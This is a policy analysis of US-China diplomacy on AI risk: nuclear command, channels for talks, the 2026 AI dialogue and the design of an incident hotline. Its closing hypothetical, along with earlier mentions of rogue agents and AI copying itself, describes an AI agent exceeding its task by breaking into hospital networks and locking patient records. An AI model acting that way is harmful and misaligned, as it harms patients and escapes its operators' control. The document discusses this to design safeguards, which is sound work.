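Inspectors could not verify human control the way they once counted warheads. A state would have to open its most secret systems to a rival, and software that requires a person's approval during an inspection could run without that approval the next day. Lin (2025) acknowledges in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that agreements to restrict AI are hard to verify, and recommends that states also set limits for themselves.

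The promise to keep nuclear decisions under human control depends less on inspection than a limit on missiles does, because leaders have their own reasons to keep it. Few presidents want a machine, or a junior officer using one, to decide to start a nuclear war. Leaders will be most tempted to break the promise when they are quickly losing a war, which is also when it matters most and when outsiders are least able to check whether it is being kept.

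A ban on arming large uncrewed submarines or bombers with nuclear weapons would be easier to monitor than a rule about software. Satellites and spies could detect trials of these craft, though a rival could not always tell what they were carrying. Governments could also exchange their written rules on who may approve which strikes. Shanahan warns that just believing a rival is automating its nuclear command could be destabilising, so even incomplete evidence is worth having.

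After a mistaken strike, the government responsible could hand over a record of who approved it, when, and what they saw on screen. The state that was hit might suspect a forgery, but it could compare the recorded times with its own radar data. A government that had promised to keep such records would find it awkward to have none.

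## Choosing a channel between rival states

A government that sends the wrong people can waste a meeting both sides wanted. This happened at the first official US-China talks on AI, held in Geneva in 2024, when the United States sent technical experts and China sent diplomats.

### Leaders' summits

At a summit, two leaders can commit every part of their governments at once, including armed forces that would ignore a request from a trade ministry. Officials usually negotiate the text beforehand. US-China summits have produced the 2024 statement on nuclear decisions and the 2026 agreement on an AI dialogue and an incident channel.

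Leaders have little time for each subject. The Shenzhen meeting of November 2026 lasted about an hour, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and Trump's opening remarks alone covered the Strait of Hormuz, Iran's nuclear programme and American farm exports. AI gets a sentence or two, and officials have to work out afterwards what those words require. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University, quoted in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), said working teams should now communicate more to put the leaders' understandings into practice.

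A summit promise may also lapse when the leaders who made it leave office. Trump told Xi that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". An official who has to rely on the two leaders' promise in 2030 will need a written text.

### Official dialogues

Between summits, officials can meet regularly to draft definitions, exchange information and prepare agreements for their leaders to approve. They cannot go beyond their instructions, and the ministry in charge largely determines what they discuss. Foreign ministries know how to negotiate but often lack technical staff, while regulators understand AI companies but cannot speak for the armed forces.

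Dialogues are also easy to suspend. In July 2024 China stopped talks on nuclear arms control after a single round, in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. A government that wants to show displeasure can cancel a meeting with almost no harm to itself, so an AI dialogue may end over a dispute unrelated to AI.

### The US-China record from 2024 to 2026

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold official AI talks when they met in California in November 2023. The delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 but issued no joint statement. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, writes that the Americans wanted to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese foreign policy experts wanted export controls lifted.

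In August 2024 Beijing still spoke of holding a second round at an appropriate time, but none followed. There are several likely reasons, though they were not officially stated. The United States had refused to ease chip controls in exchange for Chinese safety commitments, so China's delegation had little to gain from returning. The American experts had not found counterparts who could discuss their subject in detail. Trump then won the November election, and by spring 2025 the two countries were in a tariff war. The summit channel still worked after the dialogue had stalled, since the nuclear statement of November 2024 came from a meeting between Biden and Xi in Lima.

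AI returned to the agenda when Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* reports that his remarks on the flight home suggested the leaders had discussed little about AI beyond shared safety standards. His trade representative said they had not discussed chip controls. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) recounts that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on keeping AI models from non-state groups, and that the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed an "intergovernmental dialogue" on 19 May.

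The White House had not formally announced any dialogue when Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compared the two governments' accounts. The Next Web found no schedule, working group or signed text. A contributor to *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum from Stanford University's DigiChina, was more positive and counted the start of new institutions among the summit's profound but less noticed achievements. That was a reasonable hope in May, but the two sides took four months to hold a meeting.

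They met on the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington in September. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who lead the two countries' trade negotiations, ran the talks. China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The first official AI dialogue of any kind had been the Geneva talks. Bessent called the September talks "very successful" in CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). The Chinese side described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), but that description gives little detail about what anyone said.

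Putting AI under the trade mechanism has advantages because Bessent and He report directly to their leaders, and their teams had already met for seven rounds. But Bessent and He also bargain over tariffs, so they may be tempted to treat a safety measure as a concession and expect something in return. Neither of them commands armed forces or supervises an AI laboratory, so they will need other officials to take part if they discuss a malfunctioning agent or an automated warning system.

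The agreement came at the end of Xi's visit. The White House published a fact sheet late on 25 September, and the Chinese government published its own account the next day. The American wording in the table comes from Berkowitz's report, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), and the Chinese wording is translated from Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026).

| | White House | Chinese account |
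|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | China-US Artificial Intelligence Dialogue |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | Risks and benefits related to artificial intelligence |
| Incidents | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |

The American and Chinese accounts agree on almost everything except what to call the technology. The White House said both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", but the Chinese account keeps the ordinary term, AI. According to Reuters, Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of the new term. For now the difference is mostly in wording, but if Trump's science adviser defines "super intelligence" more narrowly than AI, the two accounts will no longer cover the same systems. A delegation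 could prevent this by adding a short description of the systems covered to both accounts.

Berkowitz also noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify for the channel or what each government would tell the other. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but analysts thought its working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

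The incident channel still seemed to be a plan in November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) summarised a speech in which Bessent said that a coming dialogue would give the two sides a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents. At a meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI's safety risks. The unwritten understanding on military decisions that Bessent later described came from the same meeting.

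UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese newspaper report, said China and the United States had confirmed 27 November for their next AI dialogue. Three days before that date, Caixin still gave only the month. By early December, no public report appeared to confirm the meeting, and neither side had published a result. *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI on 1 December, reviewed the year's three summits and the latest disputes without mentioning AI talks. The officials may have met privately or postponed the round, so it is best treated as unconfirmed. A named contact in each government would be a better sign for the dialogue than another warm statement. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

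### Military-to-military talks

Defence officials and commanders can agree on how their ships and aircraft behave near each other, when to give notice of exercises and whom to call after an accident, but they cannot change who has authority to launch nuclear weapons. The United States and China have had a maritime safety agreement since 1998 and a defence telephone link since 2008, and in 2014 they agreed on rules for encounters at sea and in the air. They have no publicly known military talks devoted to AI, although the September agreement included speeding up work on crisis communications.

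Military contacts between rival states tend to fail when they are most needed. China cancelled several kinds of military talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023 its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. American officials regard a crisis line as protection for both countries. Some Chinese officials fear it would encourage American forces to operate closer to China's coast, and compare it to a seat belt for a speeding driver.

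Military talks would be better suited to dealing with AI errors in the field than to setting broad principles. Suppose an uncrewed American boat turns towards a Chinese frigate because its software has mistaken the frigate for a buoy. The frigate's captain needs to know within minutes whether anyone is steering the boat. Without explaining how their software works, the two navies could agree that every uncrewed craft near the other side's ships must have an operator who can be reached by radio and can stop it.

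### Unofficial talks among experts and scientists

Former officials, scholars and scientists cannot commit their governments, so their talks work best when people in power will listen to at least some of them. The Pugwash conferences are the clearest precedent.

In the 1960s, Western scientists at Pugwash and similar meetings argued that missile defences would make the arms race worse, since each side would build more missiles to get through them. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected the same argument when American leaders put it to him in 1967. Five years later his government signed a treaty limiting missile defences. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista credits Soviet scientists who took part in such meetings with helping to change the policy. The Soviet Union had other reasons to sign, including the cost of missile defences and the fear that American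 ones would be better, so it is uncertain how much the scientists contributed.

A 1986 experiment had a more visible effect. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismometers near the nuclear test site at Semipalatinsk. American officials had long doubted that Moscow would allow foreign instruments there. The experiment weakened one argument against trying to verify a test ban, though it did not end nuclear testing.

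The longest-running US-China dialogue on AI and national security, between Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing, began in 2019. Its participants have discussed military AI and published a glossary so that both sides could use the same terms. Brookings published the dialogue's report on non-state groups before the May 2026 summit, and Bessent then named the same danger when he described the planned protocol. The sequence is only weak evidence that the talks influenced policy, because both governments already feared misuse of AI by terrorists and criminal gangs, as South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) points out.

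The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading computer scientists and governance experts, mainly from China and Western countries. They first met in Britain in October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, participants including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao signed a list of red lines. They said no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, help design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out serious cyberattacks on its own. The list gave officials usable wording two months before the Geneva talks. The United States and China have not jointly adopted it.

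Participants in unofficial talks can also press governments to talk to each other directly. In October 2025, the New York-based National Committee on U.S.-China Relations convened American and Chinese experts, who discussed proposals for more official communication on digital issues. They sent both governments recommendations in their *Consensus Agreement* (2025). An official AI dialogue followed within a year, but many other people had also asked for one.

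Showing that unofficial talks changed policy requires tracing an idea from a meeting to an official, and then to a decision the government would not otherwise have made. For AI, the public record contains only parts of that path. For example, experts had discussed human control of nuclear decisions for years before Biden and Xi endorsed it, but the United States had already promised it in 2022. If the talks influenced either government, it was more likely China's, whose internal debates are hard to see from outside.

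Participants can make their influence easier to trace by writing a short proposal, naming the ministry that could carry it out and asking officials afterwards what became of it. They also need to know who still has access to officials at home. A retired American general who advised one president may be unwelcome in the next administration, and a Chinese professor may have to repeat the official position whenever others are taking notes.

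### Contacts between AI safety institutes

AI safety institutes are public bodies that test models and study their dangers. Their scientists can agree on how to run and report a test, which diplomats could not do alone, but the scientists cannot promise that their governments will act on the results. In 2024, ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, formed an international network, and some of them have since tested models together.

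China is outside the network. In February 2025 it launched its own equivalent, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which links several research institutions and has no single laboratory like Britain's. The Carnegie Endowment notes that China has begun to invest more in AI safety, for example at the Shanghai AI Lab. American scientists therefore have more potential counterparts in China than they did during the Geneva talks.

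The American institute also has a competitive purpose. CAISI's public work on China so far has largely been evaluating Chinese models that anyone can download, such as DeepSeek V4. Chinese scientists may hesitate to explain a model's weaknesses to an organisation that publishes how far behind the model is. The two sides could begin with a fictional model and compare how each would report a dangerous result. The same staff could later help with the incident channel. Paul Triolo told VOA that the channel's technical staff might work within existing safety institutions.

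### Multilateral forums

In a multilateral forum, states that don't build frontier models can put pressure on those that do. Rivals can also meet there when their bilateral talks have stopped. These forums can produce widely accepted principles and sometimes treaties, but they are slow, and the most powerful states can refuse to join any agreement the others reach.

The conferences on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) show how support can fade.

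| Conference | States that backed the final text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 attending | No | No |

Russia did not back any of the three texts, none of which is binding. The Seoul text included a sentence on keeping people in control of nuclear decisions. China declined to endorse that text, but two months later, in Lima, Xi agreed to a similar promise with Biden. There he could accept one sentence without accepting the rest of a document that other countries had written.

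China still supports wider rules for military AI. In November 2026, the Chinese and Dutch foreign ministers called for international regulation and supported a role for the United Nations, according to *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*, a report by the Egyptian outlet El Balad that relayed a Hong Kong newspaper's account. The Dutch government co-founded the REAIM conferences, so it could use the statement to ask Beijing which parts of the Seoul text China could accept.

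States have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014, under a convention that restricts particularly cruel or indiscriminate conventional weapons. A group of government experts agreed on 11 guiding principles in 2019, including that people remain responsible for decisions to use such weapons. The talks have not produced a treaty. The group decides by consensus, so any state can block a text, and the United States and Russia have resisted binding rules. China has supported a ban, but only on autonomous weapons that meet several criteria, including that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. Such a ban might cover almost no weapons that anyone plans to build.

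In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments and others to discuss policy. Its first meetings are scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body can impose rules, and their mandates exclude military AI.

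The United States was one of the two states that voted against the panel's members when the Assembly approved them, 117 to 2, in February 2026. The panel could still help US-China talks by giving both sides a description of a risk written by neither government. But because Trump opposes global AI rules, an American official would probably do better to use the panel's findings quietly than to cite the UN as the reason for acting.

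### The United States and Russia

The United States and Russia have no publicly known official dialogue on AI, but they have older lines of communication, including the 1963 hotline and centres that have exchanged notices about missiles and other nuclear matters since 1988. In 2013 the two countries agreed to use the centres for warnings about cyber incidents as well. The Obama administration used them in October 2016 to warn Moscow against interfering in the American election. The centres could also carry a notice about a stray AI agent, if both governments still answer such messages.

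Putin, Xi and Trump may have created a new opening for discussing AI when they held their first three-way meeting, in Shenzhen. *APEC Summit* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that they declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and promised to discuss reducing nuclear risks. Its summary of the declaration doesn't mention AI, but American officials could raise AI in early-warning systems as a nuclear risk without asking Moscow to accept a separate dialogue.

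### Matching risks to channels

The table below is a judgement based on who has the authority and knowledge each risk requires. Most risks need more than one channel, because the people who can work out an answer can rarely approve it.

| Risk | Best place to start | Who else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents that act without orders | Official dialogue | Safety institutes for technical facts, leaders for the gravest incidents |
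| Weapons knowledge for non-state groups | Official dialogue, with biosecurity and cyber officials | Safety institutes for testing procedures, multilateral forums for common export rules |
| Misjudging a rival's lead | Unofficial talks | Leaders, once experts have found wording that does not sound like a threat |
| AI in nuclear warning and command | Leaders' summit | Military staff to turn the promise into procedures |
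| AI errors in conventional forces | Military-to-military talks | Leaders, if the armed forces stop speaking to each other |
| Surveillance and job loss | Multilateral forums and industry bodies | Domestic regulators |

For the September agreement, this means the trade officials can keep running the dialogue but should not try to settle everything in it. They could use their sessions for incidents involving companies and pass the nuclear wording to officials who work for the two presidents. A separate group should then report on each subject, so a cancelled trade round does not stop work on all the subjects.

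### The case against talking

Some American critics think talks with China become a substitute for competing with it. In 2023 Mike Gallagher, then chair of the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, accused the Biden administration of "zombie engagement", saying officials delayed sanctions and export controls to secure meetings. If a rival can postpone such measures just by agreeing to meet, it gains time to buy chips and train models.

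The events of November 2026 count against this as a general rule. The US Commerce Department issued new restrictions on remote access to chips three days before Trump met Xi, and American agencies warned companies about doing business in China less than two weeks after the meeting. Critics could answer that Washington might have done more without the talks, and could cite its earlier decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chips. A government can reduce the danger by refusing to delay any measure in exchange for a meeting. The September agreement also doesn't limit AI development, so the leading side can talk without slowing down.

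The think tank NIPP predicts that Beijing would ignore an AI agreement while American courts enforced it. This concern applies more to arms control than to discussion. A state that sends incident reports and gets none back loses much less than a state that stops training models while its rival continues.

Leaks are a more practical concern. VOA reported that Trump has made clear he doesn't want the United States to share its technological lead. An engineer trying to be helpful can reveal more than a diplomat would. Guest and Williams identified this danger in their study of unofficial talks, but still considered such talks worth holding on suitable topics. A delegation can clear its technical material in advance and bring someone whose only job is to stop a conversation that starts to reveal too much.

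People who want stricter rules worry instead that leaders will use talks as an excuse not to regulate their own companies, though states can do both at once. Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin, welcomes the incident channel but points out that it works only after something has gone wrong. He wants the next talks to cover what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, goes further and wants lawmakers to urgently pause advanced AI development. Her demand shows that the dialogue would do little to satisfy someone who thinks the danger is close, though she was not criticising it.

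Chinese officials also have reason to doubt the talks, because they see Washington asking for cooperation on safety while restricting the chips Chinese companies need. Beijing called the November rules "economic coercion". He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told Global Times that Washington must take concrete steps to address the problems it has created.

The Carnegie Endowment opposes offering China chips in exchange for cooperation, and says a grand bargain to end the AI competition is neither realistic nor desirable. Its position still allows narrow talks on dangers that threaten both the United States and China. The Cold War offers some support for combining restrictions with talks, since the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc from 1949 onwards and still negotiated limits on missiles. But those export controls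 did not usually cover what was being negotiated. Chips determine how fast China can develop AI, so Chinese negotiators have more reason than Soviet ones did to link export controls to the talks.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship can bear, according to VOA. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) predicts that the chip restrictions, an unfinished tariff deal and political changes in Washington will test the relationship further. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. Since the AI dialogue is part of the trade talks, officials who want it to survive should agree before then that it will continue even if the truce ends.

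## Setting up a channel for AI incidents

A government needs an incident channel most when its other contacts with a rival have broken down. The United States and the Soviet Union set up communication lines that stayed open through wars and boycotts. The United States and China have also set up several lines, but Chinese officials have often declined to answer them in a crisis.

### Four lines between Washington and Moscow

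In October 1962 Washington needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode a 3,000-word letter from Khrushchev, and a tougher message arrived before the White House had finished its reply. The two governments agreed on a hotline the following June, which Kennedy (1963) called a "limited but practical step". It began as a pair of teleprinters joined by a cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link through Tangier as a backup, according to a treaty summary from the Aerospace Corporation (2021). The hotline has never been a telephone. Each government promised to deliver messages promptly to its own leader, the U.S. Department of State notes.

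The hotline proved useful on 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards the ship. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Kosygin, the Soviet premier, that the aircraft were only going to investigate. Kosygin passed this on to Egypt, and the flight caused no clash. Leaders can also use a hotline to make threats. Two days later, Kosygin used it to threaten military action unless Israel stopped fighting.

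The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 was meant to stop American and Soviet warships and aircraft from harassing and colliding with one another. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the two navies agreed on rules of conduct, gave three to five days' notice of dangerous activities, and met every year to review incidents. They reported incidents through the naval attachés at their embassies instead of setting up a new line. At the June 2016 meeting in Naples, the Americans complained that Russian ships and aircraft were coming too close and told the Russians this was "just not helpful", according to the head of the US Navy (Stars and Stripes, 2016). The complaint didn't settle the matter, since the United States reported two close encounters in the Mediterranean at about the same time.

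The meetings continued, however. The U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021) records one held seven years after Russia seized Crimea. The two sides had toasted the agreement's fortieth anniversary, but the Naval Historical Foundation (2022) expected no celebration of the fiftieth in May 2022, when Russia was waging a full-scale war in Ukraine.

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to create in 1987, mostly handle routine messages. Their staff work round the clock and exchange short, fixed-format notices, such as warnings of planned missile launches. They exchanged more than 25,000 notices under New START alone. In November 2024 Russia fired a new missile, the Oreshnik, which could have carried nuclear warheads, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Moscow had sent a notice through the centres shortly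 before, so the launch did not surprise American officials.

The 2013 agreement on cyber incidents also linked the two countries' computer emergency teams and added a telephone line between the White House and the Kremlin. When the White House used the centres on 31 October 2016 to warn against interfering in the election, Moscow acknowledged the message and gave a noncommittal reply. American officials saw no attack on the vote count, but Russia may never have planned one. Emails its hackers had already stolen kept appearing online. Moscow also learned little from the warning. The messages about the *Liberty* and the Oreshnik were more useful because each gave the other side a fact it needed.

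### Why Beijing often does not answer

In *Seatbelts for Speeders*, Freeman and McFarland (2026) describe American attempts to reach Chinese leaders during crises. After American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, President Jiang Zemin for several days refused to take President Clinton's call. In April 2001 an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan, and the American ambassador waited 12 hours for the foreign ministry to take his call. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Elmgren and Koh write that calls on the leaders' hotline went unanswered in both crises, though the two papers may be describing different calls in 2001. In 2023 China refused a call about the balloon that the United States had shot down.

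China did take a call in autumn 2020, when General Mark Milley, the top American officer, phoned his Chinese counterpart to say that the United States was not about to launch a surprise attack. American officials had learned that China feared one before the US election. Freeman and McFarland think China took the call because it believed that American military action might be imminent. In 2023 it had no such fear, and its defence ministry said the United States had not created the "proper atmosphere" for talking.

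Freeman and McFarland give several reasons for China's reluctance to use hotlines, besides the complaint that hotlines embolden American forces. Chinese strategists write about crises as chances to show resolve and gain leverage, which a quick reassurance would waste. Some Chinese scholars say that a weaker military power has more reason to keep its rival uncertain. China's political system also discourages officials from speaking to foreigners until the leadership has decided what to say, and that decision can take days. A junior official who talks too early may face charges of foreign influence.

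These explanations are inferences from China's conduct and publications, and some of them fit AI accidents poorly. For example, telling China that an American company's AI agent has entered a Chinese hospital's computer systems does not make it easier for the US Navy to operate near China. Such a notice is more like the 2020 call, because it gives Beijing information it badly wants. Hierarchy is still a problem, especially when an official has to admit that a Chinese company is at fault. A channel is therefore more likely to work if junior staff can acknowledge messages and send basic ones without asking the leadership first.

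### What the September agreement leaves open

Each government has published only one sentence about the channel, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. Neither has explained what counts as an incident, who will staff each end of the channel or what must happen after an alert.

Before the summit, American officials proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* reported that the alerts could cover a rogue AI system anywhere in the world, and actions by an autonomous system that might look like an attack. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to Business Standard. By early December, neither government had published operating rules for the channel.

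In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) advises judging the agreement as a confidence-building measure because it has no means of enforcement or verification. The Straits Times reported that Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, called an AI hotline "a step in the right direction". How much a hotline would help depends on choices that officials may not have made and have not announced.

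### What to report, and who must report it

The narrowest useful **definition of an incident** comes from Elmgren and Koh, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. It would cover a single event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse, compromise or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. This excludes slow problems, such as a model gradually becoming less accurate. But it would also exclude an agent that has entered a power company's network and not yet done anything, even though a warning would help most at that stage.

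Another option is to define incidents by which systems the AI has entered. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants red lines around nuclear command and protections for energy, finance and healthcare, in proposals that grew out of talks between Brookings and Tsinghua University, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. A similar list could also define the channel's scope. Officials would report any case where an AI entered a listed system without orders, even if it did no damage. The list would have to name sectors, since neither side will tell the other where its most important computers are.

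A wider agreement could also cover planned events. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other about nuclear accidents and some planned missile launches. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, suggests a similar agreement for AI that would include notice of major training runs and new AI-enabled military systems. These notices would reveal far more about a country's progress than accident reports would, so they are better left until the basic channel works.

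The threshold for notifying the other side is harder to set than the definition. A low threshold catches more serious incidents, but the people who receive the notices may stop paying attention. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200 cross-border AI incidents occur each year and two are serious. If the sender reports all 200, the duty officer sees about four a week and a serious one every six months, and might act promptly on only 30% of them. If the sender reports only the five that look worst, the officer might act promptly on 95%. But the sender may leave out one of the two serious incidents, because an intrusion into a billing server, for example, can look harmless until it spreads.

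| Rule | Notices a year | Serious incidents reported | Serious incidents acted on in time, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report everything equally | 200 | 2 | 2 × 30% = 0.6 |
| Report only the worst | 5 | 1 | 1 × 95% = 0.95 |
| Send 5 urgent alerts and put the rest in a weekly summary | 200 | 2 | 95% + 30% = 1.25 |

Using two levels works best here, even if officials read the summary as carelessly as they would read 200 separate notices. The sender could improve the result by upgrading an incident as soon as it spreads. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers handled about 2,000 New START notices a year without such careless reading, because most were predictable and staff could check them against a list. AI incidents are less predictable, so someone has to judge each one.

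Governments can only report AI incidents they know about, so the weakest part of the current plan is the domestic duty on companies to report them. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, notes that the nuclear centres carry news of governments' own actions, whereas companies hold the facts about AI. She considers a similar AI channel pointless unless those companies are regulated. Elmgren and Koh agree that domestic reporting is underdeveloped but would start the channel anyway, because waiting for good reporting rules may take too long.

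Setting up the channel before the reporting rules is reasonable if governments can use it to ask questions as well as send notices. A victim's government could then ask about an intrusion even if the other government hasn't heard of it. But it could ask only after the victim had noticed the damage, so the reporting rules should follow quickly.

Existing rules do not fill the gap. California gives AI companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Its law counts a loss of control only if someone dies or is hurt, so the Medicare breach would probably not have qualified. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. Under both laws, companies report to state offices, which do not conduct relations with China. China's 2025 rules require some companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, but the rules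 mainly concern a company's own networks. Each country needs a rule that covers harm its companies' AI agents do abroad.

### Who sends the message, and in what form

Each government could put its end of the channel under its leader's office, armed forces, foreign ministry or AI regulator. Leaders' offices have the most authority but cannot deal with five alerts a year and 195 lesser incidents. Jiang proposes a military hotline, which would suit a clash between automated cyber defences. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian agencies because China tends to cut military contacts first when relations worsen. Calls on the existing defence telephone link also need 48 hours' notice.

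They suggest that the State Department host the American end, with technical help from CAISI, the government's model-testing centre. The department already runs the American end of the nuclear centres. In China, the foreign ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration, the main AI regulator, or let it take the lead. This arrangement suits accidents involving companies. The navies need their own line for incidents involving uncrewed boats, and both offices need a way to contact their countries' leaders at any hour if an AI agent reaches a nuclear system.

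A message must also reach the people who will otherwise misread the event. Norway notified Russia weeks before launching a research rocket in January 1995, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews. They took the rocket for a possible missile, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. The same mistake would occur if an AI office received a warning and did not pass it on while the cyber command prepared to retaliate.

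A written message has advantages over a spoken one because officials can translate it carefully and keep a record of it. Freeman and McFarland add that a text system could let a junior official confirm receipt without giving a formal reply, an idea they take from Ruhl. But confirmation helps little if nothing follows. When a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone in 2016, the ship's crew acknowledged the Americans' radio messages and then ignored them. A telephone line is still useful for urgent questions once both sides have read the first message.

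The first message could use a fixed form in both languages. Besides the basic facts about the activity, it should state how to stop it, when the next message will come and what the sender knows about the cause. Jiang's proposal would let a government describe an operation as accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. "Still under investigation" is the safest description in the first hours, because a government that calls an operation accidental and later has to retract that will find it harder to get its next message believed.

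**Authentication** means proving that a message comes from the other government. AI can imitate a minister's voice, and an AI agent that has stolen passwords could send convincing emails. For the 1963 hotline, each side prepared the coding tapes for its own messages and delivered copies through its embassy, so the two could communicate secretly without sharing their national ciphers. Officials could deliver digital keys the same way. They should also keep the equipment off the ordinary internet and have a second route ready. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has a project called CATALINK to build a communications system that can keep working in a crisis.

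### Deadlines, secrets and practice

An agreement has to specify when a time limit begins. If it begins only when a company is certain of the cause, the company can delay its report for weeks while it investigates. The convention on nuclear accidents that followed Chernobyl requires states to notify others "forthwith", without giving a number of hours. An AI agreement could be more exact. In an urgent case, a company might have four hours to tell its government after the first sign that its agent has entered a listed system abroad, and the government might then have two hours to send an alert. Short limits lead to mistakes, so each side should be free to correct its first message without penalty.

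Whether the channel lasts will depend partly on **protecting secrets**, Paul Triolo told VOA. The victim needs to know how to stop the agent, but not how capable the model is or how its developer trained it. The two sides could also agree not to publish a notice or use it as grounds for sanctions. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings proposes "selective sharing", starting with limited information, including incidents already in the news. That would give both sides practice before they have to report anything painful.

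Some follow-up questions are essential, but unlimited questions would let a rival turn every accident into an inspection. An agreement could allow five questions in the first day, all about stopping the harm, and accept "not yet known" as an answer. Questions about causes could wait for a later meeting. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren would make that meeting part of a standing dialogue, which would also write shared definitions and notification procedures. They would model it on the US-China maritime safety talks because those talks have a narrow subject and a regular schedule.

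Regular tests take little effort and expose mundane but serious faults, such as a phone number that nobody answers at night. Operators of the Moscow hotline send each other test messages every hour, and the American side has sent passages from Shakespeare. An AI channel could have a daily test and a fictional incident every three months, with only one side knowing the time in advance. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology write in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two capitals "need a habit of talking". Elmgren and Koh also recommend routine exchanges between emergencies.

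### A hospital network goes down

In this hypothetical case, an American company tells an AI agent to collect published medical statistics. The agent breaks into the network of a hospital group in Chengdu and locks its patient records. It is mid-morning in China and late evening in Washington.

| Hour | Situation | What the message says | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The hospitals have cancelled operations, and technicians have traced the traffic to an American data centre | China gives the start time, the affected systems and the network addresses, and asks the United States to stop the activity | The request goes to a company's public inbox, and the agent keeps running |
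| 2¼ | A duty officer in Washington opens the alert | The United States confirms receipt, says it is investigating and promises another message by hour 4 | Beijing cannot tell whether Washington is investigating or stalling |
| 4 | The data centre's owner has found the customer, which has stopped the agent | The United States says that a company's agent was responsible and that it left a program on two servers, which will lock the records again | The technicians restore the records, the program locks them again, and the accident looks like a second attack |
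| 8 | Most of the hospitals are working again | China asks whether the agent reached other networks. The United States names one more hospital and says it does not yet know whether the agent copied any data | The other hospital's records fail the next morning |
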